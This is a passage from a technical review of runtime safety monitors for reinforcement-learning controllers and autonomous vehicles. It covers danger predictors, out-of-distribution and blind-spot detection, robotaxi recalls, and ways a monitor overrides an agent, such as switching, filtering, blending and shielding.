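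This interval shows how precisely the trees determine their own average, not how often the forest is right about the agent. With 400 trees and the same level of disagreement, the upper bound would be 48 per cent and there would be no alarm, although the evidence of danger would be no weaker. In practice, using the upper bound has the effect of lowering the alarm threshold when the trees disagree.

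The team tested SMARLA on 1,000 new episodes of each of three standard problems. In Cart-Pole, a cart balances a pole and must stay within 2.4 units of the centre of its track. In Mountain-Car, an underpowered car rocks back and forth in a valley to climb the right-hand hill, and must not cross the left-hand border. In the highway problem, a car drives on a three-lane road for up to 30 time steps and must avoid other vehicles. SMARLA predicted all 99 violations in Cart-Pole, all 132 in Mountain-Car and 40 of the 59 highway collisions.

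Zolfagharian and colleagues also compared three triggers, each with an alarm threshold of 50 per cent. The table gives the number of false alarms and the average number of time steps left before the violation.

| Trigger | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 11 false alarms, 104.5 steps left | 2 false alarms, 74.2 steps left | 46 false alarms, 3.1 steps left |
| Forest's probability | 2 false alarms, 96.5 steps left | 1 false alarm, 62.7 steps left | 40 false alarms, 2.9 steps left |
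| Lower bound | 0 false alarms, 83.4 steps left | 1 false alarm, 50.8 steps left | 38 false alarms, 3.0 steps left |

In Cart-Pole, the upper bound gave about 21 more steps of warning than the lower bound, but with 11 false alarms in 1,000 episodes. The gain was larger in the worst case, where the shortest warning was 67 steps instead of 8. On the highway, the upper bound gave almost no extra warning, and false alarms outnumbered the collisions that SMARLA predicted. The team reports that an average of 44.6 per cent of the episode remained when the highway alarm went off, but this is only about three steps, and in the worst case one step remained. A cart drifts towards the end of its track over dozens of steps, whereas a collision may involve a vehicle that has only just come within range of the agent's sensors.

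Because SMARLA groups states by their Q-values, it puts a harmless state and a dangerous one in the same group if the agent gives them the same values. The forest can then distinguish them only by the other groups the agent has visited. SMARLA also ignores any group that was absent from its training data, which is one reason unfamiliar situations need a separate detector. The team let every episode run to its end to count correct predictions, and no fallback controller took over, so the results do not show how many violations the warnings would have prevented.

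### Learning when to switch

A sensible alarm threshold depends on how disruptive an intervention is. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) accounts for this disruption when training the monitor. The paper simulates a six-rotor drone that has to follow a route inside a geofence, a box of permitted airspace. The fallback controller turns off the rotors and opens a parachute, so a needless intervention ends a mission that could have continued.

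Their monitor is a learning agent with two actions, continue and deploy. It receives a reward of −1 if the drone leaves the geofence, −α if it deploys the parachute, and 0 otherwise. Suppose it had to choose between deploying now and never deploying, and the parachute always kept the drone inside. If the chance of leaving is p, continuing gives an average reward of −p and deploying gives −α, so the monitor should deploy when p is greater than α. With α at 0.1, it should deploy when the chance of leaving exceeds 10 per cent. The real decision is more complicated because the monitor can wait and decide later, but a larger α still makes it less likely to deploy.

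The simulator uses more than 250 variables. Lazarus and colleagues gave the monitor only nine: distance to the geofence and speed, each in three directions, wind speed in two, and whether the parachute is open. The monitor calculates a weighted sum of these for each action and picks the action with the higher total. The team chose this method over a deep neural network because engineers have to be able to verify the monitor. However, a weighted sum of distance and speed cannot reproduce a curved boundary such as 12d − v² = 0.

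Training was difficult because reinforcement learning needs random exploration, and deploying the parachute is irreversible. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of random deployment at each step would end 63 per cent of 1,000-step flights early. In the first experiments, the monitor deployed the parachute on every flight. The team solved this by taking the initial weights from flights under a simple rule that deployed the parachute at a fixed distance from the geofence.

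This rule was also the baseline. In random winds that blew the unprotected drone out of the geofence on about a quarter of flights, the learned monitor achieved a consistently better balance between staying inside and deploying the parachute. This is plausible, because a fixed distance doesn't distinguish a drone drifting along the boundary from one flying straight at it with the wind behind it. However, the test covered only one simple route, and the parachute model affects only vertical motion, so its drift may differ from a real parachute's.

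Even a temporary intervention has drawbacks. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives abrupt braking and aggressive steering as examples. It proposes changing the agent's action earlier if that action might lead to an emergency intervention.

### When the safety constraint is wrong

All these monitors depend on a definition of what is unsafe. In SMARLA's version of Cart-Pole, an episode counts as unsafe only if the cart goes too far from the centre. If the pole tips more than 12 degrees, the episode ends but still counts as safe. A monitor could therefore score perfectly without ever warning that the pole was about to fall.

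Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints*, use the term "hidden unsafe states" for unsafe states that the stated constraints classify as safe. The constraints may be wrong because the surroundings have changed unexpectedly or the machine has been damaged. In their example, a controller tries to keep an inverted pendulum upright by applying a horizontal force of 2 newtons to the left or right. The pendulum is a bar 1 metre long with a mass of 2 kilograms.

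Simple mechanics shows how a hidden unsafe state can arise. Assume that the bar is uniform, pivots at its base and receives the force at its top. At a tilt of θ, gravity pulls it over with a torque of 9.8 sin θ newton-metres, and the controller can resist with at most 2 cos θ. The two torques are equal at 11.5 degrees, so a bar at rest beyond that angle will fall whatever the controller does. If the constraint allows tilts of up to 20 degrees, the monitor will classify a bar at rest at 15 degrees as safe although it is certain to fall. A designer could correct the constraint by calculating the recoverable set, but if a fault later halves the available force, the limit drops to 5.8 degrees and the corrected constraint will also allow tilts from which the bar cannot recover.

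Ro and colleagues propose a second learning component, the Safety Estimator, which learns from the safety monitor while the controller learns its task. It estimates which states are hidden unsafe states and blocks actions that it classifies as unsafe. To do this, they modified the Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning uses to calculate a state's value from the values of the states that follow it. When applied to danger, such a rule can mark a state as unsafe because unsafe states tend to follow it. In the pendulum experiment, the estimator reduced the number of violations by 37 per cent and the controller learned faster.

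Because 63 per cent of violations remain, this method is an aid to training and not yet a safeguard. Ro and colleagues leave open how to ensure that the estimated unsafe region contains every state that is actually unsafe, and how to use what the estimator has learned to correct the monitor. Until someone solves the first problem, a cautious designer could let the estimator add restrictions but never remove any. Its mistakes would then reduce performance but not weaken the original protection, as long as the estimator could not block the fallback controller.

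Other methods try to learn what counts as safe. *TraCeS* (Low and Kumar, 2025) infers this from a small amount of labelled data by estimating how each decision contributed to the outcome. *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) uses demonstrations by experts who respect constraints that the agent cannot observe. These methods need informative examples. Experts who always stay well away from a danger, for instance, provide little evidence of where it begins.

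### Recent predictors and the cost of early warning

A fall predictor for humanoid robots shows how earlier warnings can increase false alarms. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on simulated walks with pushes, slips, trips and delays. They labelled the first two-thirds of each run as safe and the last moments before impact as falling, and left out the part in between because it is hard to say when a stumble becomes a fall. Extending the "falling" label from the last 0.1 seconds to the last 0.4 seconds increased the average warning from 0.29 to 0.70 seconds, but also raised the share of stable states that the network misclassified from 0.04 to 0.16 per cent.

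Both error rates are small per prediction, but the network makes 50 predictions a second. If the errors were evenly spread, 0.16 per cent would mean almost five false alarms a minute, and where falls are rare, most alarms would be false. However, errors probably cluster around the deliberate disturbances in the data, and the predictor raised no false alarms when the team pushed a real robot in controlled tests. *Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) also reports no false alarms for a real-time predictor on two-legged robots. By the time SafeFall gives a warning, the robot has left the states from which it could stay upright, so the warning activates a second learned policy that protects the robot's head and hands in the fall.

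Warning time alone is a poor measure of a predictor. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a detector that raises an alarm immediately on every run has an excellent detection time but no practical value. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that also penalises false alarms. A failed run scores the fraction of the run that remained at the first alarm, or zero if there was no alarm. A successful run scores one if there was no alarm and zero otherwise. The overall score is the mean of the failed runs' average and the successful runs' average, so a detector that always raises an immediate alarm gets 0.5, as does one that never raises an alarm.

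ReAP combines a check of the current camera image with a prediction of what the robot's proposed actions will lead to, and raises an alarm if either indicates too much risk. On a simulated robot arm under a learned policy called OpenVLA, the current-state check scored 0.671, the prediction 0.683 and the combination 0.701. The best earlier method scored 0.622. Another method, FIPER, was better at separating failed runs from successful ones, but its first alarm came 81 per cent of the way through a failed run on average, compared with 33 per cent for ReAP. (Both averages count a missed failure as 100 per cent.)

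*ProbGuard* (Wang, 2025) reports the longest warnings, predicting traffic violations and collisions up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that produced no false alarms. This is a maximum, so it does not indicate the typical warning time.

Developers often set the monitor's alarm threshold using only successful runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) acknowledges that this limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the monitor will detect failures. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) also used failed runs. They marked when each one went wrong and trained a small network on the robot policy's internal signals, so that it learned what precedes a failure instead of what follows one.

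They then looked for an alarm threshold that would, with high confidence, give a false alarm in at most a set share of successful runs and an alarm before the failure began in at least a set share of failures. The method met both targets in every run for which it certified a threshold, while the methods they compared it with met both in 57 to 71 per cent of runs. The network takes less than a millisecond per step and also predicts the type of failure, such as a failed grasp. In real-robot experiments, the team used these predictions to correct the policy and improved its success rate.

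The certification assumes that new runs resemble those used to set the threshold. On tasks missing from that data, the false-alarm target held in 40 to 86 per cent of certified runs. For the other methods, the figure was at most 21 per cent.

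## Recognising situations the simulator did not cover

A trained policy returns an action for any input, however strange. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, call this failing silently, because the output doesn't indicate that the situation is new. Danger predictors have a similar weakness because they learn from recorded runs.

Suppose engineers train a driving agent in a simulator that has only dry roads and private cars. An overturned caravan then gives the agent an input unlike its training data, and a detector can find it by comparing the two. A gravel road may look ordinary, but the brakes no longer slow the car at 6 m/s² as they did in the simulator. A detector can find this by comparing the car's motion with a model's prediction. An ambulance may appear to the agent as a large white vehicle because the agent's inputs leave out the relevant feature.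 Neither comparison reliably finds the ambulance, so someone who can see the difference has to point it out.

### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is the distance to the nearest state in the training data. If a car is travelling at 28 m/s with a gap of 50 metres, and the nearest recorded state is 25 m/s with a gap of 54 metres, the differences are 3 m/s and 4 metres, and the straight-line distance is 5. This calculation mixes metres with metres per second, so the designer has to rescale the variables, and the choice of scale determines how much each difference counts. Distance is also less informative for large inputs such as camera images, where a passing cloud can change more pixels than a pedestrian.

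A density score measures how common a combination of values was in training. Suppose speed averaged 20 m/s with a standard deviation of 5, and the gap averaged 60 metres with a standard deviation of 15. Speed and gap had a correlation of 0.9 because the agent kept further back at higher speeds. At 27.5 m/s, gaps of 82.5 and 37.5 metres are equally far from the average gap. Under a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, model of the data, however, the density at the shorter gap is about 1.8 billion times lower, because the agent almost never drove fast with so little room. Few real machines produce data that fit a Gaussian model, and Haider and colleagues suggest using a neural network to model the process when the data do not fit.

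To measure ensemble disagreement, developers train several networks from different random starting points to predict the same quantity. If five networks predict that the car's next speed will be 19.3, 19.4, 19.4, 19.4 and 19.5 m/s, their standard deviation is 0.06 m/s. If they predict 17, 18, 19, 20 and 21 m/s, it is 1.4 m/s, which suggests that the training data was not enough to determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is reliable, because networks trained on the same data can share the same mistake. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, point out that uncertainty estimates mislead when the inputs lack a relevant feature, because the agent then makes its mistakes where its confidence is high.

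Designers usually have no examples of unknown situations, so they set the threshold from ordinary runs. They often choose the score that 99 per cent of fresh, ordinary states stay below. In a monitor that checks ten times a second, the other 1 per cent would cause an average of six false alarms a minute. Requiring several high scores in a row would reduce this number but delay every genuine alarm.

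### What counts as unknown

An agent has no equivalent of an image classifier's list of known classes, outside which everything is unknown. Haider and colleagues identify three reasons why a situation may be unknown to an agent: the environment changed after training, the agent explored too little of it, or the agent learned too little from what it encountered. Engineers could in principle discover gaps in exploration or learning in the simulator, so the paper concentrates on changes in the environment, which they could not discover there.

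The strictest definition treats every situation that did not occur in training as unknown. This allows strong guarantees, since the agent's behaviour in every known situation is already on record, but it rules out generalisation. For example, if a car had trained at 20.0 and 20.2 m/s, driving at 20.1 m/s would count as unknown.

Looser definitions count a situation as known if it is similar enough to those seen in training, and Haider and colleagues list seven kinds of similarity. A detector can compare single states, whole trajectories, or the process that produces one state from another. It can also compare the context (fixed properties such as friction), the meaning of the input (the objects in an image, not its pixels), the expected future reward, or the task itself. Some of these are hard to use, since the reward is seldom available in operation and Haider and colleagues know of no universal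 way to measure meaning. A simple comparison of trajectories can also go wrong, because a path with a familiar shape in a new place may score as less similar than a nearby path with a completely different shape.

### The robot-arm experiment

Haider and colleagues tested how much the choice of definition matters, using a simulated robot arm trained to pick up a box and carry it to a target. The agent received 25 numbers describing the gripper, the box and the target, and it succeeded in 99 of 100 runs under training conditions. The team then froze the policy and recorded 100 runs under each of five changes to those conditions. They counted a run as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

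They built three detectors from 100 ordinary runs:

- S-KNN measures the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded one.
- LSTM, named after a type of neural network with a memory, predicts the next several states and measures the error.
- PEDM predicts the next state from the current state and action, and measures the error.

The three detectors were first evaluated with a standard measure, AUROC, with every step under changed conditions labelled as unknown. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The detectors averaged 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90, so they appear good and interchangeable on this measure.

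The team then set each threshold at the 99th percentile of ordinary data and checked whether the alarm came early enough to prevent the fall. To find the deadline, they replayed each dangerous run and stopped the arm one step before the fall, then two steps before, and so on until stopping it prevented the fall. On average, the arm had to stop between 10 and 20 steps before the fall, depending on the change. S-KNN detected an average of 52 per cent of dangerous events in time, LSTM 55 per cent and PEDM 65 per cent. The three detectors also raised alarms in 85, 84 and 81 per cent of harmless runs, respectively. The table shows the results for PEDM.

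| Change | Successful runs | Dangerous runs | AUROC | Dangerous runs flagged in time | Harmless runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box starts near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Box moves at 0.25 m/s | 44 | 68 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

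AUROC was misleading here partly because a detector can score well by noticing any change, whether or not the change matters. It also doesn't measure timing, so LSTM had an AUROC of 0.98 with the sphere even though it often raised the alarm only after the fall. AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold either, but a real monitor needs one. If each ordinary step has an independent 1 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, a run of 50 steps has a 40 per cent chance of at least one alarm even when nothing has changed. Some of the alarms in harmless runs may therefore have been unrelated to the altered conditions.

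The moving box gave the worst result, but the detector was only partly responsible. Even with a perfect detector, stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 dangerous events. This fallback was too weak for the disturbance, as it was in Al-Eryani's overloaded phone network.

The best detector also depended on the change. S-KNN caught 11 of the 12 dangerous events with the box near the edge, against 9 for PEDM, because an extreme position is visible in a single state. PEDM did better with the heavy box, catching 13 of 30 dangerous events against 3 for S-KNN, because the weight becomes apparent only once the robot tries to lift the box. A designer could run both detectors together, but this would cause even more false alarms.

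Haider and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution detection is sensitive but not specific. Their 2024 results come from one simulated task, and newer detectors may do better. Even with a high AUROC, such a detector would still have to recognise unfamiliar situations in time for the system to respond before anyone could call it a safety mechanism.

### Checking the world against the model

PEDM learns what normally follows each action, whereas ModelPlex works from equations that engineers have used in a safety proof. Fulton and Platzer explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* how ModelPlex converts a proved model into arithmetic checks that can run during operation. It also produces a proof that the checks are correct.

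ModelPlex produces two kinds of check. Before the machine acts, a controller monitor tests whether the safety proof covers the proposed action. Afterwards, a model monitor tests whether the new state could have followed from the old one under the model's equations. If a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 6 m/s² for a tenth of a second, its speed should fall to 19.4 m/s and the gap to a stationary obstacle should shrink by 1.97 metres. If gravel reduces the braking to 4 m/s², the speed falls only to 19.6 m/s, and the model monitor reports a violation.

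Real sensors are noisy, so a practical check needs some tolerance. If the designer accepts errors of up to 0.3 m/s, the monitor misses the discrepancy of 0.2 m/s. After half a second of braking, the discrepancy reaches 1 m/s, which is easy to detect, but by then the car has travelled another 9.5 metres. The monitor also cannot check how well the car brakes until it brakes. A car that cruises onto gravel without braking may pass every check and still be unable to stop within the modelled distance.

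Fulton and Platzer built these checks into a learning method called Justified Speculative Control. At each step, the method checks whether the last transition fitted the model. If it did, the agent may choose only actions that the controller monitor allows; otherwise, it may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe, even while learning, provided the model accurately describes every transition that can follow an allowed action.

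The argument for giving the agent more freedom when something has gone wrong, perverse as that seems, is that the model's list of safe actions is no longer justified, so restricting the agent to it may do no good. For a car or an aircraft, a designer would normally prefer to switch to the fallback controller. However, if engineers calculated the recoverable set from the same model, that set is no longer justified either. It would be better to design the fallback for a wider range of conditions than the agent, for example by assuming weaker brakes.

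In the tests, an agent controlled a car that had to follow another without hitting it or losing track of it. After 1,000 training steps, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning crashed from 10,644 of 12,848 starting states, while the monitored agent never crashed. But the monitored agent lost track of the leading car from 12,559 states, so it followed successfully from only 289, compared with 42 for the ordinary agent. Even after 100,000 steps, the monitored agent succeeded from only 473.

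Fulton and Platzer then broke the model's assumptions by shifting the car's relative position by 2 units in 5 per cent of steps. The proof no longer applied, but only 3 to 7 starting states led the monitored agent to crash, depending on how long it had trained. They also tried rewarding the agent for returning to conditions that the model described. When half of all steps included a shift, this modestly reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash, from 41 to 34.

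### Finding blind spots

Ramakrishnan and colleagues define a blind spot as an observation that corresponds to at least one real situation where the agent's action is unacceptable. In their example, the agent sees an ambulance and a large white car as identical. "Large white vehicle ahead" is then a blind spot, because driving on is right for the car but wrong for the ambulance. An unusual-input score or a physical model might not identify the ambulance either. More training cannot solve the problem while the inputs stay the same, because a policy that learned to pull over for ambulances would also pull over for every large white car.

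The method learns from an expert who can see the missing feature. The expert may give corrections, by watching the agent and labelling its actions acceptable or unacceptable, or demonstrations, by performing the task while the agent compares each of the expert's actions with the one it would have taken.

Both kinds of feedback are noisy. If one in 100 large white vehicles is an ambulance, an agent that meets 50 such vehicles has a 61 per cent chance of receiving only acceptable labels, even though the observation is a blind spot. With demonstrations, the expert and the agent may also choose different actions that are both acceptable. An expert who overtakes on a clear road, for example, has not shown that staying behind would have been dangerous.

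Ramakrishnan and colleagues interpret the labels with a statistical procedure called Dawid-Skene, which alternates between estimating which observations are blind spots and estimating how often blind spots and safe observations receive each label. For example, suppose that 10 per cent of observations are blind spots and that these receive an unacceptable label 30 per cent of the time. When the labels come from corrections, safe observations never receive an unacceptable label, so a single one proves that the observation is a blind spot. Five acceptable labels lower the probability from 10 to 1.8 per cent. If the labels come from demonstrations instead, and safe observations also produce a mismatch 10 per cent of the time, one mismatch in five labels raises the probability only to 10.9 per cent.

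A random forest then learns to predict blind spots among observations that the expert never labelled. Because blind spots are rare, the team repeated examples of them in the training data, then adjusted the alarm threshold to match their estimated frequency. The prediction works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. Ambulances are usually large, for instance, so size is a useful clue even without a siren.

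The team tested the method on two simple games, using an altered version of each as the "real world" and a program as the expert. In Catcher, the agent had learned to catch falling fruit, but in the altered version some fruit was bad and the agent could not tell which. In Flappy Bird, the agent had learned to fly high before passing between pipes, but in the altered version it had to fly low near copper pipes and could not tell which pipes were copper. The team scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of blind spots found and equals 1 for a perfect predictor.

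In Catcher, with an expert who objected only to seriously bad actions, corrections gave an F1 of 0.64 on observations that appeared in the feedback and 0.52 on new ones, while demonstrations gave 0.21 and 0.27. A good player avoids bad fruit, so the demonstrations contained few situations where the agent would go wrong. Sampling states at random and comparing the agent's action with the expert's raised F1 to 0.84 and 0.83, but putting a real car into random states would be unsafe.

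The team also let the agent ask the expert what to do whenever it predicted a blind spot. In Flappy Bird, with the same kind of expert, an agent that never asked scored −316 and one that always asked scored 12.7. The agent trained on corrections asked 14 per cent of the time and scored −125, a large improvement but still far from safe play. The agent trained on demonstrations asked 23 per cent of the time and scored −186.

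When the expert reviewed the demonstrations and removed the harmless mismatches, the score fell to −373, worse than never asking for help. The corrected labels made the agent less cautious, and it asked only 5 per cent of the time and flew high past copper pipes without help. More accurate labels can evidently make an agent less safe if they come from the wrong situations.

Corrections also leave a gap, because the expert intervenes before the agent reaches the most dangerous states, which therefore never receive a label. Ramakrishnan and colleagues addressed this by estimating where the agent would have gone next and marking those states as unacceptable too, which improved performance in both games. They had not yet tested the method with people, who react more slowly than a program and may object to an action only after the agent has moved on to another. In a moving car there may also be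 no time to ask anyone, so a predicted blind spot would have to trigger a fallback.

### Harmless novelty and dangerous familiarity

A lorry painted in an unusual pattern may produce a high novelty score even though it doesn't change what the car needs to do. A monitor that stopped the car on a motorway for every such alarm would create a danger. A novelty alarm could instead make the operating envelope more cautious. For example, if an unfamiliar surface caused the monitor to lower its assumed braking to 3 m/s², the trigger boundary at 20 m/s would move from 38.3 to 71.7 metres. The agent could keep driving when the road was clear, and a false alarm would slow the car somewhat instead of stopping it suddenly.

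A situation can also look familiar and still be dangerous. In December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled its driving software because of how it behaved around school buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus with flashing lights sometimes moved off before the lights went out. School buses are a common sight, and the cars had already responded to them, so a novelty detector would probably have given no warning. An expert who labelled the decision to move off as unacceptable would have exposed the fault.

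Correcting a known fault can also be hard. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the school-bus update had worked. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

A recall by Zoox, another robotaxi company, is closer to a case of a missing feature. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software might not detect heavy smoke. In June 2026 an empty Zoox vehicle drove into a smoke-covered fire scene that had no cones around it, then braked hard and tried to steer away. Zoox found no similar event in its records and updated the software on all 105 affected vehicles. Campbell (2026) notes in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* that the regulator had recently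 called on companies to improve how their vehicles respond in emergencies.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the vehicle detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept it into Salado Creek, and the company recovered it four days later, according to Traffic Technology Today. Nobody was hurt. Another empty Waymo vehicle had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April.

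The software had detected the water and judged that it might be impassable, although it may not have been able to tell how deep it was. It then slowed the vehicle when it should have stopped. The Next Web attributes the failure to the lack of any rule that would stop the vehicle for water in its path. A better novelty detector would have added little, because the software had already identified the possible hazard.

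Waymo recalled the software on 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads with an increased risk of flooding. This restriction acts before a vehicle reaches the water, so it does not depend on the vehicle's own assessment of the water, but it does need timely weather information. The Next Web reports that it failed to prevent a later incident in Atlanta, where roads flooded before the National Weather Service had issued a flash-flood alert.

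## How a monitor overrides the agent, and what flight tests showed

On the flooded road in San Antonio, the detection worked but the response was inadequate. To turn an alarm into a different action, a monitor can replace the agent's action, adjust it, mix it with the fallback controller's action, or remove options before the agent chooses. We can compare these methods using the earlier example of a car that is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². The agent commands the car to hold its speed.

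### Switching and latched switching

A switching monitor, as in Simplex, passes on either the agent's action or the fallback's. While the gap to the obstacle is above the trigger boundary of 38.3 metres, the car holds its speed. Below that, the fallback brakes fully. Engineers can analyse this rule easily because only two actions are possible, but its simplest version may switch rapidly back and forth between them. After a tenth of a second of braking, the car has slowed to 19.4 m/s, which reduces the trigger boundary to 36.2 metres. The car is 36.4 metres from the obstacle, so the monitor returns control to the agent, which holds its speed and almost immediately crosses the boundary again. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter. It can wear out the machinery that moves the controls, interrupt equipment on board and make the ride unpleasant for passengers.

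One remedy is hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for taking control and giving it back, as the pendulum's monitor did. Another is latching, which keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met. This condition might be a set time, a particular state of the machine, such as a complete stop for the car, or a human operator's decision to return control. Latching prevents chatter but makes each false alarm more disruptive.

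The system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016 keeps control for only one manoeuvre. It pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 g) and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is going to clear the ground. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The manoeuvre therefore cannot start during a landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. Hobbs and colleagues say this ranking was critical to getting the system accepted. One pilot indicated that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

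The designers therefore had to know how late a recovery could start. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they were no longer comfortable waiting. Based on the results, the designers do not count a recovery as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which it would just scrape the ground, so the monitor has only that short window in which to act without annoying the pilot or hitting the ground.

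### Filtering

A filter changes the agent's action only as far as safety requires. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, define it as a constrained minimisation:

u_act = the action u that minimises ‖u_des − u‖², subject to BC_i(x, u) ≥ 0 for every i.

Here ‖u_des − u‖² is the squared distance between the agent's action and a candidate action. Each BC_i is a barrier constraint, which has the form

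BC(x, u) = ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)).

The margin h is zero at the edge of the recoverable set and positive inside it. ḣ is the rate at which h would change under the candidate action. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero.

For the car, h is 12d − v², where d is the gap and v the speed. If the car accelerates at a, h changes at the rate −12v − 2va. Choosing α(h) = h, in units of one per second, turns the barrier constraint into a limit on acceleration:

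a ≤ h/(2v) − 6.

At a gap of 50 metres, h is 200 and the limit is −1 m/s². The filter therefore changes the agent's command from holding speed to braking at 1 m/s². If the agent were already braking at 4 m/s², the filter would change nothing. At 33.3 metres, where h is zero, only full braking satisfies the constraint. A designer who wanted the filter to intervene later could choose α(h) = 4h. The filter would then let the car hold its speed until the gap shrank to 38.3 metres, but it would have to increase the braking much more sharply after that.

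The method works only if the agent's action affects ḣ, the rate at which the margin changes. If the margin were the gap alone, it would shrink at the rate v whatever the agent did with the pedals at that instant, so the filter would have no basis for choosing between actions. Aircraft pose the same problem because their controls affect their position only through speed and direction. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) compare several ways to build a suitable margin for an aircraft in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*.

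Such constructions can require more than the machine can do. A simple one for the car keeps the speed in metres per second from exceeding the gap in metres. At 20 m/s with a 20-metre gap, it calls for braking at 20 m/s², more than three times what the brakes can provide. The designer could cap the command at the brakes' limit, or relax the safety constraint when no available action satisfies it, but Molnar and colleagues point out that both methods lose the formal guarantee. They left a rigorous treatment of these limits for later work and tuned their filter until its commands stayed within reasonable bounds in simulation. The margin 12d − v² avoids the problem because it includes the braking limit.

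Designers also have to choose how to measure "nearest". An aircraft's acceleration and roll rate have different units, so Molnar and colleagues give each part of the action a weight. These weights affect whether the filter tends to avoid a collision by slowing down or by turning.

### Blending

Singletary and colleagues use a weighted average instead of a minimisation:

u_act = (1 − λ) × u_des + λ × u_b, with λ = exp(−β·max(0, h)).

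The fallback's action is u_b. The margin h comes from simulating the fallback from the current state, and β sets how small h must be before the fallback has much influence. At 50 metres, the simulated car stops with 16.7 metres to spare. If β is 0.1 per metre, λ is exp(−1.67), or 0.19. The agent's command to hold speed has a weight of 0.81 and the fallback's full braking has 0.19, so the car brakes at 1.1 m/s². When the margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and the fallback has full control.

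Blending takes less computation than a filter because it needs only the value of h. A filter needs the gradient of h, meaning how the margin would respond to a small change in each state variable. When h comes from a simulation, finding the gradient requires working out how the whole simulated path would shift, which takes a lot of computation for a machine with many state variables.

However, the calculation of λ does not take the agent's intended action into account. At 50 metres, the car would brake at 4.4 m/s² even if the agent was already braking at 4. Averaging two sensible actions can also produce a bad one. If the agent steers left around an obstacle while the fallback steers right, an equal blend goes straight ahead. The safety proof still holds because the fallback takes over completely at the edge of the recoverable set, but the blend may have brought the car there unnecessarily.

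### Shielding

If the agent chooses from a small set of actions, the monitor can remove the unsafe ones. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two arrangements. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

Suppose the car's agent can accelerate at 3 m/s², hold its speed, brake at 3 m/s² or brake at 6 m/s², and each choice lasts half a second. At 20 m/s with a gap of 45 metres, accelerating would leave the car at 21.5 m/s with 34.6 metres to go, but it would need 38.5 metres to stop, so the shield removes that action. Holding speed would leave 35 metres when the car needs 33.3, so that action remains available.

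To calculate a shield for a larger problem, a computer first marks the states in which harm has occurred, then works backwards. It also marks any state where, whatever the agent does, the surroundings could force it into a marked state. It repeats this until there are no more states to mark, and the shield permits only actions certain to lead to an unmarked state. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle models with billions of states, though real applications may need far more. The machine could still end up in a marked state, for instance if the model is wrong, so the designer also needs a fallback such as braking or landing.

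Planning for the worst possible surroundings can leave the agent with no permitted actions. A probabilistic shield therefore accepts some risk. It permits an action if the agent could still keep the chance of harm over a set number of steps within a limit after taking it. This does not cap the total risk. In the paper's example, a risky action has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm, and the limit is also 10 per cent over four steps. The shield permits the risky action at every step because the agent could always act safely afterwards. Taking it four times in a row gives a 34 per cent chance of harm.

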